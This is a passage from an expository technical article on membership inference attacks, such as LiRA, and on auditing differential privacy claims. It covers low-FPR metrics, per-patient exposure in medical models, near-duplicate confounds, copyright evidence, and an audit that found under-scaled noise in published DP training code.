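2. Collect their answers. For each shadow model, the auditor notes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion spreads out values that would otherwise crowd near 0 and 1, and the results roughly follow a bell curve.
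3. Fit two bell curves. One has the mean μ_in and variance σ²_in of the models that trained on the record, and the other has the mean μ_out and variance σ²_out of the rest.
4. Query the target model. The auditor converts its answer in the same way, to a number c, and compares the heights of the two curves at c:

Λ = N(c; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(c; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large Λ is evidence of membership. Suppose the target model gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 98.9%, which is a log-odds of 4.5. If the shadow models that trained on the photograph average 5 and the others average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, then Λ is about 20, meaning that a model that trained on the photograph is about 20 times as likely to give this answer as one that didn't. If the photograph is easy, so that the averages are 5.2 and 5 with the same standard deviations, Λ is about 0.9 and the answer is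 almost no evidence either way.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this method because it shows that thresholding the true likelihood ratio gives the highest TPR of any test with the same FPR. LiRA reduces the whole model to one number and assumes normal distributions for that number, so it only approximates the ratio, and a better attack may exist.

Training the shadow models takes the most computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or about a day on one machine. The same models can be used to test every record, because each record is in half of the training sets. The researchers also tried an offline version, which trains only models without the target records, so training can finish before the auditor knows which records to test. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most a fifth lower than the original version's.

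### From accuracy to the true positive rate

Early papers reported accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

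The loss-threshold attack has a similar fault. It was 60% accurate against an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss it was always right, because those images were all non-members. The attack is therefore better at identifying non-members, while adversaries usually want to identify members.

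Other papers reported the area under the curve (AUC). An attack usually gives each record a score, and the auditor chooses a threshold above which a record counts as a member. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area beneath it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Carlini and colleagues object that more than half of this area comes from thresholds with an FPR above 50%, which no adversary would use.

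False positives matter because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose a clinic trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an adversary tests everyone in a city of a million. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags about 10,000 people as patients, so even if it finds every patient, ten of every eleven people it flags are non-members. At a rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about 100.

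Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for every record | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models used to train one classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, with guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
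| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy in the table, but at an FPR of 0.1% it finds seven times as many members as the classifier does. The choice of measure also changes which models look private. Measured by AUC, models that did worse on new data leaked more. At low FPRs, however, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though they classified about 90% of new images correctly, compared with about 65% for the ImageNet models.

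Very low false positive rates (FPRs) are estimated from very few false alarms. Each CIFAR-10 model had 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to 0.25 false alarms, and pooling ten repetitions of the attack brings the total to two or three. An auditor needs a confidence interval before relying on such a figure.

### Name and shame

The TPR at a low FPR is still an average over everyone in the dataset, so it can hide the exposure of one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrates this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes 1 if one fixed person, say Alice, is in the training data and 0 if she is not. It fully exposes Alice and reveals nothing about anyone else.

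Suppose an auditor puts a random half of a dataset D into training and then attacks all |D| records. For everyone but Alice, the attack can only guess, so it calls members and non-members "member" equally often. Any advantage comes from Alice. She is in the training data half the time, and when she is, identifying her adds one success among |D|/2 members, which raises the TPR by at most 2/|D|. Averaging over the two cases gives

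TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

Consider a defence that reveals whether Alice was in the training data but nothing about whether anyone else was. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, an attack's true positive rate (TPR) cannot exceed 0.102%, which looks like excellent privacy. Adding another 50,000 people halves the difference and makes the defence look even better, although Alice is as exposed as before. Auditing Alice alone, over many training runs, would give a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 0%. The defence also satisfies differential privacy only with a δ of 1, which guarantees nothing, because datasets with and without Alice never give the same output.

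Ordinary training has a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. They set a separate threshold for each image so that LiRA wrongly flagged it in only 0.1% of the models trained without it. With these thresholds, LiRA correctly flagged the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The usual measurement, with one threshold for the whole population, gave a TPR of 4%.

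The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. Exposure fell quickly after the top-ranked images, and the attack's pooled TPR on even the 500 most exposed was only 63%. Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues suggest planting canaries that leak as much as the most exposed real record. Using 500 mislabelled images as canaries and 64 models, they came close to the result for the most exposed image.

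The population figure is useful to a company that wants to know how many of its customers an attack would expose. But a privacy claim is usually a promise to each person in the data, and a low average does not support that promise.

### Medical models and their most exposed patients

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured individual exposure in seven clinical datasets. Two contained chest X-rays, from different hospitals, and the other five contained mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The largest had 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, taking standard precautions against overfitting.

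They fitted LiRA's two bell curves for each record and used a formula for the AUC of an attack on that record alone:

AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. The formula uses the AUC again, but the AUC's usual fault is less serious here. When the AUC for a single record is close to 1, the two curves barely overlap, so an adversary can identify that record with few false positives, but an AUC of 0.7 is harder to interpret.

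In every dataset, the attack worked almost perfectly on a few patients, although its overall performance was close to guessing. Some patients remained exposed when the attacker had only part of their record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or a single lead of a twelve-lead electrocardiogram.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model in the comparison, one in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type, and one in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a more powerful type of network. With higher-resolution images, the rate for the same transformer was one in 10. Diagnoses also improved as the models grew, so hospitals may have to choose between accuracy and privacy. Strictly, these rates are for images, because the skin dataset doesn't identify patients and the study counted each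 picture as a separate person.

Knolle and colleagues then looked at the most exposed 1% of records and found that small groups were often over-represented relative to their share of the dataset. In the emergency data, Black patients were over-represented by 31%, patients on Medicaid by 126% and patients with cancer by 18%. Among the mammograms, extremely dense breasts appeared more than eight times as often as expected. Findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained to predict only breast density.

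Across the datasets, larger groups tended to be less exposed, but the correlation was weak to moderate, so group size explains at most part of the difference in exposure. Knolle and colleagues also warn that differences in breast density probably affect the comparison by race in the mammogram data.

Moritz Knolle told MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, that previous assessments had "only ever measured the average risk across all patients". But the experiment by Aerni and colleagues had already measured individual exposure in photographs, and the *Nature* paper acknowledges earlier signs that risk is uneven. The paper's more modest claim, to be one of the first patient-level audits of diagnostic models, is easier to defend than Knolle's.

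The researchers also trained models with DP, and exposure fell as epsilon fell. At an epsilon of 1, the attack on a few patients still did better than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee held, because it covered single records and some patients had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires DP that covers all of a patient's records together.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports a further effect of including a patient's data, which does not involve an adversary. Adding someone's past records to the training data changed a model's predictions on that person's later records, even when their health had changed. The model had probably learned to recognise something about the patient instead of the disease. A person who contributes data could therefore receive a wrong diagnosis later. For auditors, a new X-ray can look like a member because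 the model trained on the same patient's old one.

### How repeatable the scores are

The CIFAR-10 and medical experiments drew all their training sets from one fixed pool of records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exaggerates how exposed the records are. Two random halves of the same pool share many records, so models trained on them are more alike than models trained on independent samples. Their outputs vary too little, which makes the "in" and "out" curves narrower and better separated than they should be.

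When each training set takes N of the N₊ records in the pool, the measured variance is roughly 1 − N/N₊ times the true variance, or half of it when N is half the pool. Correcting for this in the AUC formula lowers an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88. This overcorrects if some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which does not depend on the pool. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also propose training on different fractions of the pool to separate the variation due to sampling from the variation due to training.

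Some of the patients whom the *Nature* study placed above 0.95 may therefore belong below it. The finding that a few patients are exposed while the average is low is more reliable, because the bias inflates the average too. How much of the bias matters also depends on the threat model. An adversary who knows only the general population faces the full variation between training sets, whereas DP allows for an adversary who knows every other record and so faces much less variation.

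Jälkö and colleagues also criticise using one threshold for many records. Measuring a single record's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of models, so auditors usually pool the scores of many records. The pooled FPR may be 0.1% while the attack wrongly flags some records far more often and others almost never. A defence can change how false positives are distributed across records, so pooled figures may rank two defences in the wrong order.

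The offline version of LiRA avoids this because it scores the target model's answer by its position in the record's own "out" curve. If the bell curve fits, a threshold at the 99.9th percentile gives every record an FPR of 0.1%. Jälkö and colleagues use this to recalibrate pooled scores without training more models.

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, also think that LiRA doesn't account enough for differences between records. Their attack compares a record's likelihood ratio with the ratios of randomly chosen records from the same population. At low FPRs, its TPR was over 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks. A measured TPR therefore indicates how much a model leaks to a particular attack, and a stronger attack may find more.

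### Members and non-members that differ

The measurements so far are valid only if members and non-members have no systematic difference except whether the model trained on them. This condition often isn't met when the auditor did not train the model. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The non-members for each model were X-rays from the other model's hospital. An attack that could tell the hospitals apart might score above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, even if neither model had memorised anybody. Knolle and colleagues say that their results are not comparable with the usual evaluation, but argue that a real attacker would also face differences between members and non-members.

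The same problem has undermined much of the research on large language models, which are too expensive to retrain for every test. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers instead took a released model and collected likely members, such as Wikipedia pages written before its training data ended, and newer non-members from the same sources. The first papers to do this reported AUCs of up to 0.8. Meeus and colleagues count at least ten new attacks in 2024 alone, and most of the recent work used data collected this way.

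Texts from different years cover different topics, so one can sometimes tell from a text alone that it was not in a training set. For example, a page about the Chinese balloon seen over North America in early 2023 cannot have been in a training set collected in 2022. To measure how much this affected tests of attacks, Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only the words in each text and never queries the language model. On six datasets that more than ten papers had used to test attacks, the classifier's AUC was often higher than those of the attacks.

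The result means that these tests cannot show memorisation, since a method with no access to the model can do as well. The attacks may still detect something besides dates, because a model may also have memorised some of the older texts. Before trusting an attack's score, an auditor should check how well the training records can be separated from the others without the model.

Meeus and colleagues suggest several better tests. Auditors can use the random split between training and test texts that comes with some open models. They can also insert random strings into the training data, or fine-tune a model on a randomly chosen part of a small dataset. When auditors can't change the training, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date, which should differ little.

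*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with comparisons near the cutoff date. A developer may have collected scientific papers long before the official cutoff, in which case none from the final month are members. Texts published that late have also had little time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorised them. Some developers use data from after the stated cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be members.

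*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats these problems as a question of cause and effect. It defines memorisation as the effect that including a record in training has on the attack's score, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. The design of the audit determines how hard this effect is to measure.

| Audit design | Medical equivalent | Main difficulty |
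|---|---|---|
| Many training runs, each with one record included or left out at random | Randomised trial | Cost |
| One training run, with many records included at random | Randomised trial in which patients affect one another | Each included record changes the model that scores the others |
| No new training run; the auditor collects members and non-members afterwards | Observational study | Records affect one another, and members differ from non-members |

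For audits without new training, Even and colleagues adjust for differences between members and non-members, as a medical researcher might adjust for age. The adjustment requires that every kind of text had some chance of being a member and some chance of being a non-member. A page about an event after the cutoff had no chance of being a member, so the adjustment cannot fix a comparison in which all the non-members are such pages.

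*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from the available non-members how the attack's score depends on a record's features, then predicts the scores that non-members resembling the training data would have had. These predictions may be wrong for records unlike any in the sample. Yang and colleagues therefore test the prediction step on groups of known non-members, measure how much it exaggerates the leak, and subtract that amount. On image and language data, the corrected estimates were much more stable, but they still depend on the assumption that records with the same features get the same scores wherever they come from.

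### Near-duplicates

Even a randomised test can mislead if the auditor counts a document as absent from the training data when a near-copy is in it. A news agency's story, for example, may appear on dozens of websites with small changes. If a developer leaves out one newspaper's version but trains on another's, the model will probably respond to both as it does to text it was trained on.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes between a model having trained on the exact record and having trained on a near-duplicate. LiRA normally compares models trained on the record with models trained on neither it nor anything similar. The paper adds to this comparison models trained on a near-duplicate but not on the record itself.

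In one experiment, researchers found 200 groups of similar articles in a collection of web news and fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They set the threshold of LiRA, a membership inference attack, to give a false positive rate of 1% on models that had seen neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When a near-duplicate was in the training data and the article was not, LiRA wrongly classified the article as training data 99.70% of the time. On Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. The rate stayed at 1–2% for records without near-duplicates.

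The real FPR therefore depends on how common near-duplicates are. If a tenth of the absent articles have a near-duplicate in the training data, the news result implies that an attack with a nominal FPR of 1% would wrongly flag about 11% of the absent articles as training data.

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this does not prevent false accusations. Liu and colleagues removed texts that shared 80% or more of their five-token sequences, where a token is a word or part of one, and trained again. The false accusation rate, nominally 5%, was still about 92% for articles whose remaining relatives shared 50–70% of the sequences and about 99% for those whose relatives shared 70–80%. With paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the wording, the rate was only 10%, so most of the effect comes from shared wording.

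An auditor who knows that near-duplicates are present can account for them by including them in the training data of every shadow model. The attack could then identify the exact text of the Wikipedia passages almost perfectly, but it could not do the same for images used to train classifiers. Eight altered copies of an image reduced the attack's advantage on the most exposed images from 0.55 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the copies taught the model most of what the original would have.

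How serious this error is depends on the claim. In a copyright dispute over one newspaper's text, it would lead to a false accusation against a developer who had trained only on another newspaper's version. In a privacy audit, a model that has memorised a near-copy of someone's medical notes exposes that person whether or not it trained on the original. Liu and colleagues found that an attack can reliably detect whether any member of a group was in the training data, with an AUC of 0.98 on the news articles. They recommend reporting this group-level result when nobody can rule out near-duplicates.

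### Can an attack prove that a model trained on given data?

Several authors and companies have sued AI developers for training on their work without permission, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that this evidence cannot be convincing for a commercial model. A court needs to know the attack's false positive rate, which is how often it would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on the disputed work. Measuring it would mean training the same model many times without that work, which is very expensive and needs the developer's data and methods.

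Running the attack on other texts that the model did not train on does not reliably measure its false positive rate (FPR) on a disputed article. Zhang and colleagues imagine a training process in which half of the models trained without the article still have a very low loss on it, but no model has a very low loss on any other text it did not train on. An attack based on low loss would wrongly flag the article as training data for half of these models, but a test on the other texts would put the FPR at zero.

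A publisher could also compare the published work with drafts it kept private. This would be a fair test if each version had been equally likely to appear and publication had changed nothing else. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability. In a lawsuit, some writers cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their book, but a model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

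The remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse most fully is a random canary. A publisher draws a nine-digit number at random, hides it in the code of a web page, and later checks how low the model's loss on it is compared with every other nine-digit number. A model that has not trained on the page cannot depend on which number the publisher drew. For any such model, only k numbers can occupy the k best places in the ranking, so if X is the set of possible numbers, the chance that the drawn number is among them satisfies

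FPR ≤ k / |X|

If the hidden number ranks among the best 1%, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%, and the test doesn't require retraining the model. The canary string must look meaningless so that other people don't copy it into their pages. The method works only for text published with a canary, so it can't be used for books that developers have already collected.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark: a publisher chooses words according to a secret random pattern, which leaves a statistical trace in a model trained on the text. In one example of a watermark, a passage contained 28 words or word parts from a secret list where chance would produce about 9, and the probability of a count that high arising by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. The second is a long and distinctive passage that the model reproduces, which it would be very unlikely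 to do if it had not trained on the text. This evidence is stronger when the prompt is short and does not contain the passage, because the model cannot have copied the words from the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues are concerned with false accusations, but a developer who did use the data might also escape detection. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute involving a judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer who has reworded the training texts. They wrote a program that rewords text while keeping its meaning, fine-tuned models on the reworded texts and ran eight attacks. On their scale, which runs to 1, a baseline that never queried the model scored about 0.01. The attacks averaged 0.95 on models trained on the original texts. On models trained on the reworded texts, the averages for five collections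 were between 0.11 and 0.39, and a second version of the program reduced them to between 0.02 and 0.15. They conclude that membership inference cannot be the only evidence in a copyright audit.

These objections are weaker when developers audit their own systems. A developer can include or omit a record at random, keep the rest of the data the same, including near-duplicates, and repeat the training if the model is small enough. The developer can then measure the FPR on models that did not train on the record, so they can compare it with the limit that DP sets.

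## Turning an attack into a bound on privacy loss

A developer can directly measure an attack's true and false positive rates on a chosen record by training a model many times, sometimes with the record and sometimes without it. DP limits how far apart the two rates can be, so auditors can use the measured rates to calculate the smallest epsilon the system could have, called the empirical lower bound. If this bound is larger than the epsilon the system's makers claim, the claim is false.

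### The inequality in reverse

Suppose D is a dataset and D′ is the same dataset plus one canary. The developer trains a model on one of them, and an attacker examines the model and answers "member" or "non-member" for the canary. The TPR is now the chance of the answer "member" after training on D′, and the FPR is the chance of that answer after training on D. DP sets the same limit on them as before:

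(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns this limit on the attack into a lower bound on the system's epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For example, an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% has a TPR-to-FPR ratio of 10. When δ is tiny, this means epsilon must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. The attack rules out an epsilon of 1, but it doesn't show how far above 2.3 the true value is, which could be 4 or 40.

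The guarantee covers every dataset, canary and attack, so auditors can choose any combination, and one that exceeds the limit refutes the claim. They don't need to know why the attack works, because they only count its right and wrong guesses. LiRA's scores, by contrast, depend on how well a bell curve fits the model's answers. A weak attack gives a lower bound that is too low to be informative, but only bad luck in the counts can make the bound too high.

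### Two purposes of an audit

Annamalai and colleagues distinguish two goals of DP auditing. One is to verify a stated guarantee, which gives a yes or no for a particular epsilon and delta. The other is to estimate how much a system actually leaks to a given adversary, when nobody doubts the proof but it may overstate the leakage. Sometimes an audit serves both goals. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) estimates the leakage of DP-SGD when developers shuffle the data into batches, and compares it with the guarantee calculated for independent random draws.

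The method grew out of earlier work that estimated the privacy loss of simple DP algorithms, such as those that add noise to one number, by running them millions of times. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) developed a version practical for DP-SGD, to find out whether DP-SGD protects data better in practice than its proof guarantees. For each setting, they trained 500 models on an ordinary dataset and 500 on the same dataset with a few planted records. They then tested whether a model's behaviour on the planted records showed which dataset it had been trained on.

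Auditors often planted several copies of the same record, up to eight, to make the difference easier to detect. Under differential privacy, if two datasets differ in k records, the limit on the ratio rises from e^ε to e^(kε), so the auditor divides the final logarithm by k. Extra copies help when ε is small and the effect of one record is hard to detect. When ε is large, one copy is already easy to detect, and dividing by k makes the bound much weaker.

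On a dataset of shopping records, with a proved epsilon of 4, Jagielski and colleagues' canaries gave a lower bound of 0.46, while an ordinary membership inference attack gave 0.04. Across their experiments, the canary bounds were mostly within about a factor of ten of the proved values. They took this as a limit on how far better proofs could lower epsilon. Earlier proofs had cut the calculated epsilon for DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000, but if an attack already gives a lower bound of a tenth of the current value, future proofs can cut it by at most a factor of ten.

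They also found that leakage depended on how much the random starting weights varied, which the proof does not take into account. For a small network that classified pictures of clothing, with a proved epsilon of 8, the lower bounds were between 1.6 and 1.9 when every model started from the same weights. They fell to between 0.01 and 0.20 when the starting weights varied most. Accuracy on the training data was between 96% and 98% throughout.

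### The claim made for backpropagation clipping

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues used the same procedure to look for a mistake. They tested a training method that Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) had published in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, along with its code.

Ordinary DP-SGD calculates each example's gradient and then clips it. Backpropagation clipping acts earlier. A layer's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal that comes back from later layers. The method limits the length of the input to C₁ and that of the error signal to C₂, so the gradient cannot be longer than C₁ × C₂. Noise in proportion to C₁ × C₂ then hides any one example's contribution, and Stevens and colleagues proved an epsilon on this basis.

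On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the first version of the paper reported 98.7% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.07. On CIFAR-10 it reported 74.0%, compared with 66.2% for the best earlier method, which had a larger epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues audited the settings that gave the most accurate MNIST model, which reached 98.9% with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of one in 100,000. By their estimate, this beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

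### The audit

Their canary was an MNIST test image with the wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 ordinary digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus the canary. The attack used only each finished model's loss on the canary. It output "member" if the loss was below 2.64, which means the model gave the wrong label a probability above about 7%.

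Of the models trained on the canary, 4,922 fell below the threshold, compared with 174 of the others. If the true FPR were exactly 0.174%, an epsilon of 0.21 would allow about 216 true positives in 100,000, and the attack had more than twenty times as many.

This attack would have looked harmless under the older measure, overall accuracy. It was correct about 52.4% of the time, and an epsilon of 0.21 permits an accuracy of up to 55%. The attack was strong because it was rarely wrong when it answered "member".

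The "non-member" answers also give a lower bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), because DP still applies when the two datasets are swapped. Jagielski and colleagues calculate both bounds and keep the larger. Here the "non-member" bound is only about 0.04, too low to refute the privacy claim, because the attack usually answered "non-member" for both kinds of model.

### Allowing for luck

The measured rates are estimates. If the auditor trained another 200,000 models, the counts would be a little different, and when counts are small, that can change the bound enormously. In an extreme case given by Tramèr and colleagues, an attack answers "member" for one of N models that trained on the canary and for none of N that did not. The FPR is zero and the ratio is infinite, which would seem to imply that the system has no privacy at all. Training one more model of each kind could add a miss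 and a false alarm, making the two rates equal and the lower bound zero.

To account for this, auditors replace each measured rate with the least favourable rate compatible with the count. Most use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a method from 1934. For the TPR, the method finds the smallest true rate that would give 4,922 or more successes in 100,000 with at least a small probability that the auditor chooses. For the FPR, it finds the largest true rate that would give 174 or fewer false alarms with at least the same probability. The chosen probability sets the confidence of the final result, which is 95% or 99% in many audits. Tramèr and colleagues allowed a total chance of error of one in ten billion.

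| | Measured counts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| True positives per 100,000 | 4,922 | 4,491 |
| False positives per 100,000 | 174 | 274 |
| (TPR − δ) / FPR | 4,921 / 174 = 28.3 | 4,490 / 274 = 16.4 |
| Natural logarithm | 3.34 | just over 2.79 |
| Largest ratio allowed by ε = 0.21 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Delta is one in 100,000, so subtracting it removes one model from the count of true positives. Correcting for sampling uncertainty lowers the true positives by 9% and raises the false positives by 57%. The false positives change more because there are fewer of them, and a small count is proportionally less certain. The resulting lower bound on epsilon is 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21.

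The calculation relies only on the random variation between training runs. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution of losses, and with enough runs the auditor can reach any confidence level below 100%.

The Katz-log interval is less cautious because it bounds the ratio of the two rates directly. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) use it in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They call the Clopper–Pearson method "highly suboptimal" for audits because it guards against unlucky estimates of both rates at once. For the counts above, at the same confidence, the Katz-log interval gives a lower bound of about 2.84, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters more when each training run takes a lot of compute and the counts are small.

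Some published audits have no valid interval. Annamalai and colleagues list several that report no interval. Others measure the attack's whole curve of true and false positive rates but calculate an interval that is valid for only one point on it.

### Why auditors throw models away

Clopper–Pearson intervals are valid only if the auditor chose the attack before seeing the counts. Suppose an auditor tries 25 canaries on a system whose claim is true and calculates a 99% bound for each, using separate models. Each bound has up to a 1% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high can reach 22%. Reporting only the largest of the 25 favors bounds that are too high by chance. The same problem arises when the auditor chooses among thresholds, of which there may be a thousand.

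The remedy is to choose the canary and threshold on one set of models and measure privacy loss on another. Tramèr and colleagues tried the first 25 images in the MNIST test set as possible canaries, training 1,000 models with each and 1,000 without any. They kept the image that leaked most and discarded all 26,000 models. Then they trained 2,000 more, half with the canary and half without, found the threshold that gave the largest ratio of true to false positives, and discarded those models too. Finally, they trained the 200,000 models they used for the measurement.

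Training the early models takes computing time but cannot invalidate the result. If the auditor chooses a poor canary or threshold because of chance results in those models, the attack will perform poorly on the fresh models. Jagielski and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale, training 1,000 models to choose a threshold and another 1,000 to test it.

### How many models an audit needs

The number of training runs limits the largest epsilon that an audit can show, however good the attack is. Suppose an auditor trains T models with the canary and T without it, and the attack is right every time. The true FPR might still be slightly above zero. If the auditor accepts a total error probability of α, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the FPR is 1 − (α/2)^(1/T), which is close to ln(2/α) / T. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, this limit is about 1.1%. By the same reasoning,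 the lower limit on the TPR is about 98.9%, so the largest epsilon this audit can show is ln(0.989 / 0.011), or about 4.5.

Jagielski and colleagues calculated that this limit was 4.54 for their experiments. When they switched off the noise in DP-SGD, which made the true epsilon infinite, and started every model from the same weights, the attack on the clothing pictures was perfect, but the audit reported only 4.54. The same formula gives the limits for other numbers of runs.

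| Models of each kind | Largest ε a perfect attack can show at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 9.8 |

Training ten times as many models raises the limit by only about 2.3. To refute a claimed epsilon of 8, an auditor using one canary would need almost 16,000 models of each kind, even with an attack that never failed. Lu and colleagues derive a similar limit for their own interval, about ln(N) − 2 for N runs at 95% confidence. They could do 10,000 runs for simple models such as logistic regression, but only 500 for neural networks. To avoid training so many models, later researchers have tried to audit with a single training run that includes many canaries.

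Refuting a claim of a small epsilon takes far fewer models. Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 would have been enough to reject an epsilon of 0.21 with 99% confidence. At the rates they measured, 500 models with the canary and 500 without would typically produce about 25 true positives and one false positive. After the correction, the TPR is at least 2.8% and the FPR at most 1.5%. The ratio of these bounds is about 1.9, but the claimed epsilon allows at most 1.23. Training 1,000 of these models takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. They trained the other 199,000 to push the bound up to ten times the claimed value and, they admit, to get a better-looking figure.

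### The error in the noise

An audit of this kind treats the training program as a black box, so it can show that something is wrong but not what. Tramèr and colleagues then read the code and found that the noise was too small by a factor equal to the batch size, 4,096.

Training programs usually average the loss over a batch. Each example's gradient therefore reaches the batch total already divided by the number of examples. There are two possible orders for clipping and dividing, where B is the batch size:

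- Clip, then divide: (1/B) × Σ clip(gradient) + noise
- Divide, then clip: Σ clip(gradient / B) + noise

If an algorithm clips each example's contribution to a limit C and then divides by the batch size B, one example can shift the result by at most C/B, so noise in proportion to C/B is enough. If it divides first, one example can shift the result by up to C. The code of Stevens and colleagues divided first but set the noise as if it had clipped first. Its limits were 1 for the input and 0.01 for the error signal, so one example could in principle shift a layer's gradient by 0.01, but the noise was only large enough to hide a shift of 0.0000024.

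In the paper's proof, the privacy loss grows with the square of the ratio of the largest possible shift to the noise. Noise that is 4,096 times too small multiplies that loss by nearly 17 million, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for the program as written. The program may have leaked less than that. The audit shows that its epsilon was above 2.79, but the corrected proof's upper limit is too high to help find the true value.

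The proof was still valid because it never divided by the batch size, but the accuracy figures, which were the paper's main selling point, came from the faulty program and did not hold up. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis was correct and began increasing the noise to match the theory. With the right amount of noise, the models were much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues also credit Stevens and colleagues with publishing code that reproduced every aspect of the paper, without which the audit would have been much harder.

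Tramèr and colleagues suggest a check that needs no attack. If one example can shift the batch gradient by at most s, then the gradient of a batch of B examples can be no longer than B × s. In the faulty code, B × s was 0.01, and real gradients were longer than that. They also advise authors to write out algorithms example by example. In the published description of backpropagation clipping, one line calculates the loss for a whole batch, so readers can't see when the division happens.

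### The same mistake and others like it

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar errors. In one case, the authors found and fixed the error before their paper passed peer review. The other error was in an example in TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for DP training, and was still unresolved when Tramèr and colleagues wrote. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tests its auditing method on the error of dividing before clipping. The method uses one training run, during which the auditor can see inside the training process, and it refuted the claimed epsilon at every setting tested.

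Errors of this kind may be over-represented among published methods. Lu and colleagues point out that DP violations tend to make a model more accurate, so anyone who picks the most accurate of several methods with the same stated epsilon is likely to pick a faulty one.

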